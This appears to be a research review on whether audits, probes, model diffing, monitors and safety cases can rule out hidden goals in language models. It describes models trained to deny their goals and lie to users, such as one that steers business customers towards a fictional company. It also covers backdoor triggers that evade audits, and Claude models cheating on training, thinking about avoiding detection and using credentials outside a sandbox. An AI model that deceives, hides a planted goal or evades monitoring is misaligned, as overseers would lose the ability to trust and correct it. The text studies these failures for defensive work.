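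Better agents may close part of this gap, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was not a strong investigator by the standards of late 2026. A more serious problem is the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of training best resembles the way a real hidden goal would arise.

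### Catching a lie about a goal

An auditor who suspects a particular goal can ask the model about it and use a probe to check whether a denial is a lie. To test such a probe, researchers need models that really are lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the things they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to deny a behaviour might have learned to say no without believing that it has the behaviour.

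Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed what they believed. One believed its user was a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it reasoned that the speaker was female and used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the gender but should deny knowing it, and then denied it.

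Two probes and a detector based on output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on lies that the researchers asked models to tell. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, and guessing scores 0.5. On the 13 trained models, the median fell to 0.50–0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

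Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They also point out that a model could have a goal without being aware of it. Its denial would then be honest, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, on seven of the same models and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which combine information from many layers and tokens, on about 163,000 conversations. They then tested whether the probes could distinguish a model's denials of its own hidden goal from its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, so a monitor that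 read only the text could not tell them apart. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

This is good evidence that activations can reveal more than a model's answers. Part of the improvement over the earlier probes may come from the change of measure, because balanced accuracy depends on where the cutoff is set and AUROC does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. An auditor could use it with output probabilities alone, so the result supports access to those probabilities, which goes beyond black-box access, more strongly than it supports access to the weights.

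The probes' accuracy also depended on who asked the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, whenever they asked about renting graphics processors. With users of the free service, it behaved like the original model. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and flagged 2% of honest ones, but when a free user asked, it caught only 2% of the false denials.

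An auditor who tested this model only as a free user would find nothing, even with full access to its weights. The weights contained everything needed to produce the goal, but the activations that revealed it appeared only when the prompt came from the right kind of customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues think researchers will need to better understand how models switch between such characters before they can use probes for ambitious pre-release audits.

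The probes are more useful for monitoring a model while it works. In one test, agents had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well, and after each step the probe checked for actions the user had not requested. Its AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. For one large model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitoring model did when both flagged 1% of innocent steps. A monitor does not need to find the trigger, if there is one, because it has already appeared by the time the agent takes a harmful step. These agents got their aims from instructions, so the test does not measure how well probes find aims trained into a model's weights.

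### Planted goals and natural behaviour

A planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities. The trained models scored about 86% as high as the original model on conversation, and their written reasoning was noticeably different.

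Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried to recover the rules with a logit lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of a model into words as though they came from its last layer. The tool's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, the tool also tended to work better on those with higher scores for general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So planting a behaviour crudely can make it harder to find.

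Planting a behaviour can also make it easier to find. Some models trained on documents showed traces of the planted behaviour in their activations even while processing unrelated web pages. An auditor who compares these activations with those of the model before its last stage of training might see the behaviour immediately. A goal that formed gradually over the whole of training would not stand out in this way. However, researchers train most models with planted goals to keep them secret, and a natural goal might have had no such training. Because the first difference makes planted goals easier to find and the second makes them harder, there is no simple way to estimate the success rate for natural goals from the rate for planted ones.

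Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B said that the output of a short function, called as randomNum(10, 2), ranges from 2 to 9, when it ranges from 2 to 11. The input names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

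Karvonen and colleagues made a prediction test from thousands of such experiments. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after another model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

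The tools usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. An auditor can often find a planted goal by looking for something out of place, such as reward models coming up in the middle of a recipe. When the behaviour wasn't planted, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and finding that part in the tool's descriptions doesn't show that it is the cause.

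This result is discouraging, but it does not show that the tools would miss a natural hidden goal. Misreading a function is not a goal, and a natural goal that the model represents explicitly might stand out as much as a planted one. The researchers also barred the agents from altering activations, one of the main ways to test what causes a behaviour, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict.

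### What developers find inside their own models

Developers also inspect models they intend to release, without knowing whether there is anything to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic uses interpretability in its system cards, the reports published with its models, mostly for questions that nobody can check another way, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not mention it. The cards usually warn readers not to trust such findings too much.

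When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, a natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*. The same tool helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model given only a description of the behaviour could guess the cause of that fault and of the three others in the tool's published case studies.

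In these cases, and when Anthropic examined the reckless actions of Claude Mythos 5, researchers had already seen bad or puzzling behaviour and used the model's internals to explain it. These successes are weak evidence that examining internals can reveal a goal that has not yet affected behaviour.

Developers also have to report on models in which they have found nothing new. Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it expresses more uncertainty about risk because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security lists interpretability as one source of evidence for that rating, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests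 by outsiders.

One of the tests for that release placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being evaluated, so the drop could reflect better aims, greater suspicion, or both. If researchers could find the suspicion in the model's activations and suppress it, they might be able to separate the two effects.

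### What a clean search is worth

The value of a null result depends on false alarms as well as missed goals. If a search misses a share $m$ of hidden goals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after a clean search} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

A 10% probability of a hidden goal corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a search detects 95% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 180, a probability of 0.55%. The table adds some less favourable cases, all starting from 10%.

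| Hidden goals found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0.55% |
| 58% (AuditBench's best tool) | 0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 22% (AuditBench's hardest models) | 0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, clean and flawed models are equally likely to pass, so passing is no evidence that a model is clean. The starting figure of 10% is an assumption, because nobody has good evidence about how common hidden goals are in ordinary models. An auditor who started at 50% would still put the chance of a hidden goal at 33% after the model passed a search that finds half of such goals.

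Repeating the search helps less than it seems to, because each search can miss the same goals. If five independent searches each find half of all hidden goals, together they miss only one in 32, and five clean results would lower a 10% probability of a hidden goal to about 0.35%. But if the tool always finds the same half of possible goals and never finds the other half, the first clean search lowers the probability to 5.3% and further searches do not change it.

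AuditBench's results suggest that the chance of finding a planted goal depends on the goal. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one of the models it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If every run had a 35.5% chance of success whatever the behaviour, the probability of 16 runs all failing would be less than 0.1%. If the chance of success were 1 in 16, that probability would be 36%. Changing tools helps only if the new tool can find goals that the old one misses. A sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle applied to the same 50 prompts will both miss a goal that none of those prompts brings out, and an auditor could probe the Bird Labs model a hundred times as a free user without learning anything new.

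AuditBench also has too few test cases to show that a search finds 95% of hidden goals. If a tool found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for behaviours of that kind would still be 19%. To lower that bound to 5%, the tool would have to find 59 different behaviours without a miss. Even then, the figure would apply to natural goals only if the planted ones were representative of them.

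AuditBench does not measure false alarms, and a larger benchmark of the same design would not either, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent cannot declare a model clean. A program that named every listed behaviour for every model would get a perfect score if the rules allowed enough guesses. To measure how often a search correctly finds nothing in a clean model, researchers need clean models, and they have no sure way to get one. Even the original model that Sheshadri and colleagues started from has quirks of its own, so an apparent false alarm might be correct.

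This problem is easier to solve for one named goal, because researchers can use models that they have good reason to think lack that goal, even if those models have other problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues took this approach in comparing false denials with honest ones. For the Bird Labs goal, their probe missed 6% of false denials in business customers' conversations and flagged 2% of honest ones. If the probe did not flag a denial in one of those conversations, a 10% probability that the model had the goal would fall to about 0.7%. The same result in a free user's conversation would leave the probability at 10%.

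## Narrower claims that can be checked

The claim that a model has no hidden goal covers every possible aim in every situation. An auditor who accepts a narrower claim may get one that can be checked. A developer might make these five claims about the coding assistant.

| Claim | What it covers | How to check it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest update added no harmful aim | Differences between two versions of the model | Compare their activations or outputs on the same text | The earlier version had no harmful aim, and the text brings out the differences |
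| This prompt does not trigger hidden behaviour | One input | Inspect the model's computation before acting on its output | The monitor works on triggers that nobody has seen |
| The cleaned system answers as a clean model would | Every input to one task | Combine the model's answers to random inputs | Correct answers follow a simple rule |
| Every part of this model has a known, harmless function | All parts of a specially trained model | Read the connections and test them | The explanations hold on all inputs, and harmless parts have no harmful combination |
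| The model cannot cause this harm without activating a feature on a watch list | One kind of harm, on any input | Switch the features off in test models that cause the harm | Every route to the harm uses those features |

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If an earlier version of the assistant has worked well for two years, an auditor might examine only what the latest training changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to programmers reviewing the changes in a new release instead of rereading all the code.

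Comparing the two versions cannot reveal an aim they share. An auditor could compare the earlier version with its predecessor, and so on, but the chain ends at a network with random weights. Everything the model has learned is a change from that network, so an auditor who follows the chain to its end still has to do the whole search.

Subtracting one file of weights from the other doesn't help much either, because further training usually changes many weights slightly. Researchers therefore compare what the two versions compute on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 passages of web text before and after training on a narrow subject. They averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens and translated the result into words. One model had acquired a preference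 for cats from training on only number sequences. The change in its activations translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated.

Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent these words and some text that the model wrote while they amplified the change. With five prompts of its own, the agent worked out the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the activations had 50 prompts and worked it out for 39%.

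Real updates would probably be harder to read, because the traces came from training on a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where a 2 means the agent named the topic. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results without looking at activations at all. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. For each token $v$ and text $x$, they compute

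$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the score. Suppose that after "The train leaves at", the score for "chocolate" rises from −2 to 1. Neither version would write "chocolate" there, but a rise of 3 may be among the largest for any token. By default, Kocher and colleagues take the 100 largest rises at each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts and count which tokens turn up most often.

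They tried this on a copy of the model that exploits errors in reward models. The most frequent tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements, and they related to at least a third of the 52 invented errors. An auditor would still have to work out what the model does with Kotlin, a programming language, but would know where to start. The results depended on the text used, and Spanish text produced colour words, which match an error about answers in Spanish. The method requires output scores from both versions, but not their weights.

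Other researchers look for changed features. A crosscoder can learn one list of features for two models, but like a sparse autoencoder it favours common features, and those are mostly ones that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the list for features that may differ and add a penalty for failing to predict the change itself:

$$\left\| (b - a) - (W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}})\, z \right\|^2$$

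Here $a$ and $b$ are the old and new activations, $z$ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and each $W$ holds the features' directions in one model. The method recovered relevant features in all ten narrowly trained models studied, and strengthening or suppressing those features changed behaviour.

New models often have a new design, but Jiralerspong and Bricken show that models with different designs can still be compared. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known to look for. But most of the features their method assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs, as they do for sparse autoencoders. A feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model appeared in four runs out of five, and some narrower political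 features in a Qwen model appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by other tests.

Another way to compare two models is to train both a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training only a limited number of parameters can distinguish a model with a hidden behaviour from a control that lacks only that behaviour. The method worked on five such pairs, where two prompt-based methods failed. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. The test compares how readily a particular behaviour emerges, so it suits an auditor who already suspects one.

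### Judging one input at a time

A developer can also check each prompt as it arrives, without certifying the model first. A million prompts a day would require a million daily checks instead of $10^{5000}$ in advance, and the developer doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the user supplies it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to giving the defender one more chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished. A defender who recognises a trigger can refuse to act on the output, which has the same effect as removing that part of the backdoor.

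The guarantees from their game require random triggers and extremely rare changes in behaviour. In practice, a developer would have to rely on probes and other monitors, and the main difficulty would be false alarms. Suppose a model receives a million prompts a day, typically including one that contains a trigger, and a monitor catches 95% of triggers while wrongly flagging 1% of other prompts. On a typical day, the monitor flags about 10,000 harmless prompts and one real trigger. Nobody can investigate all of those, but the developer could automatically send every flagged prompt to an older, less capable model that it trusts, though users would then get a worse answer to about one prompt in a hundred.

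Checking prompts separately also works poorly against harm that builds up slowly. If the assistant weakens a program slightly in each of 500 sessions, every session may look like ordinary carelessness. The developer would have to judge the whole history together, and there are enormously many possible histories, although only one happens.

A model could pass every check for years and still have a hidden goal that no prompt has brought out. Passing the checks may be enough for a developer who only wants to prevent harm, but it is not enough for one who plans to copy the model into a setting without the monitor.

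### Cleaning a model without finding the flaw

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that no feasible inspection could detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2022 proof that such backdoors are possible.

The defender avoids asking the model the question that an attacker may have tampered with. Suppose the correct answer is always the last three digits of the input times a fixed number, and the defender doesn't know that this number is 3. The answer for 250 should be 750, but an attacker has changed it. The defender picks a random number, such as 613, and asks about 613 and about 250 + 613 = 863. The model answers 839 and 589. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives −250, and adding 1,000 to bring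 it back into range gives the correct answer, 750.

Of the 1,000 random numbers the defender could have picked, only 0 and 250 lead to a question about 250 itself. If the attacker has corrupted more answers, the defender can repeat the procedure with fresh random numbers and take a majority vote. As long as few answers overall are wrong, the vote will almost certainly be right, though the defender never learns whether there was a backdoor.

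For predictions that are real numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These methods clean one answer at a time. For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The methods guarantee that the cleaned result is essentially what the defender would have got from a clean model generated independently of the suspect one. The proofs assume that the correct answers have a simple structure, but they need no unverifiable assumptions about the suspect model.

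That assumption is hard to meet for a coding assistant, because nobody knows a rule for calculating secure login code from the assistant's answers to random, unrelated requests. Asking for the same code in many slightly different wordings is easier but much weaker, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all similar prompts. If the trigger is the year 2024, for example, every rewording that keeps the year will set it off.

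All of these constructions are black-box, so the defender never needs the weights. The best-proven of the five narrower claims therefore does not support the idea that internal access is what makes a claim checkable.

### Running only the part that somebody understands

Internal access matters more for a different way of removing a flaw without finding it. In a 2025 exchange among safety researchers, one suggested that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. A deceptive circuit might exist in the other 0.1%, but it would not run. The trimmed model might still be useful enough to do research or oversee other models. The auditor would then no longer have to decide how much understanding is enough.

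Another researcher agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. An interpretability researcher objected to the word "understand" because a sparse autoencoder's version of a model can carry a lot of unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features, and the features may not mean quite what their labels suggest. For example, a feature labelled "a year" might have strength 1.00 for 2023 and 1.07 for 2024. The label is correct, but a later layer could use the extra 0.07 as a trigger.

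The interpretability researcher allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might fix this. Even then, 99.9% of a model would include a long tail of special rules, and nobody could be sure what they would do in combination. The researcher mainly worried about whether anyone could get that far, but thought the proposal could plausibly help if they did. That seems right, because the proposal makes completeness unnecessary but still requires the auditor to have correct explanations and a way to reason about how the parts combine.

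### Models trained to be legible

A developer can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to read.

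They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To test a circuit, they froze every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. This circuit still does its task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is frozen.

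Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Auditors want to be able to predict failures this way, from the mechanism, before anyone has tried the input.

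Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights need no explanation, so a much smaller part of the file remains unexplained.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are easier to interpret, take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They have not scaled these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

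The explanations are incomplete too. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably do something in other situations, and an auditor who wanted to show that every part of the model was harmless would have to explain those as well. Each of the three circuits studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

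Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. Changing "double quote" to "single quote" in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quote. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, and using the result in a safety argument. This would take much less compute than training a fully sparse model, but the auditor would be reading a translation and would need evidence that it left out nothing important.

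For now, the most realistic approach may be to give a small, legible model a limited job. A developer could try to train one to decide which of the coding assistant's actions need human approval, and accept that the assistant remains hard to read.

### A harm that needs a known feature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2024 Anthropic sketched one for a hypothetical model that might be capable of sabotage. The main claim is that the model could not sabotage an organisation or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor on the model's features.

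The hypothetical developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer and picks out features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. A less capable model that has shown no worrying ability to sabotage helps label the features. If a high-concern feature activates while the model is in use, the software ends the session. After more than a handful of such events, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. The developer never uses these features in training, so that training doesn't teach the model to suppress them.

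In the sketch, the developer supports the claim by examining three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malicious AI. Some of the watched features activate every time one of these models misbehaves, and switching those features off prevents the misbehaviour. Anthropic invented these results to show what a successful argument might look like, and does not think any of its sketches fully succeeds.

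The sketch also covers models that behave well only when they think someone is testing them. Researchers would state in the prompt that the model was in a test, or that nobody was monitoring it, and adjust features related to truth until the model behaved as if it believed the statement. If it behaved equally well in both cases, that would be evidence that its good behaviour did not depend on suspecting a test. This method works only if researchers can confirm that the adjustment changes what the model believes.

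Critics objected to inferring the main claim from the test models. If switching off a feature stops the harm, the harm needed that feature in that model and those situations, but other routes to the same harm may not need it. Suppose a test model plants vulnerabilities through a "vulnerable code" feature. The deployed assistant might get the same result by imitating an outdated tutorial, which would activate a feature for old-fashioned style but none on the watch list. More capable models will probably have more such routes, so the evidence is weaker for the models where the stakes are higher.

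Three test models are also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all the malicious models that training might produce, the monitor's success on all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% across all such models.

The argument could still be worth making. One safety researcher said that two conditions would make them more than 80% confident of catching any particular sabotage attempt. A single feature would have to prove necessary for sabotage across a diverse and realistic set of test models, and researchers would have to find it without searching hard through those models' attempts. If the model were also shut down after the first alarm, they thought the risk could fall more than fivefold. But they doubted that researchers would find such a feature, and worried that it would raise too many false alarms.

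The case for necessity is stronger when it follows from the harm itself. A model that plants flaws only in payment software must somehow distinguish it from other software. The auditor would still have to show that the monitored features capture that distinction. Honest work on payment software would also activate those features, so monitoring them could narrow down which sessions to examine but could not by itself identify the harmful ones.

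*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote a report of this kind for Claude Opus 4. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The finished report covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm and did not rely on interpretability. Working on a real model revealed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

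### How much of the original claim each one keeps

A fully legible model would support the broadest claim. If an auditor could explain every connection and how the connections work together, the claim would cover aims nobody had thought of, even on inputs nobody had tried. But it would apply to a different, much weaker model than the one the developer wanted to release.

Comparing the model with an earlier version comes second. This examines the real model, and the auditor doesn't have to name the harmful aim in advance. But it leaves out anything the earlier version already had, and current methods can miss changes that don't show up on the text chosen for the comparison.

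The feature-based argument ranks third because it leaves out the open-ended search for unknown aims. It would still cover every input, including unforeseen triggers, if someone could show that the harm cannot occur without the feature.

Cleaning without detection ranks fourth despite its proofs, because it protects the answers to certain simple tasks but doesn't show what the original model was trying to do. A model rebuilt entirely from understood parts would rank beside the legible model, if anyone could build it.

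Judging one input at a time preserves the least of the broader claim, although it is probably the easiest to do. After a billion checks, the developer knows only that the monitor found nothing in those prompts, and still has to check the next one.
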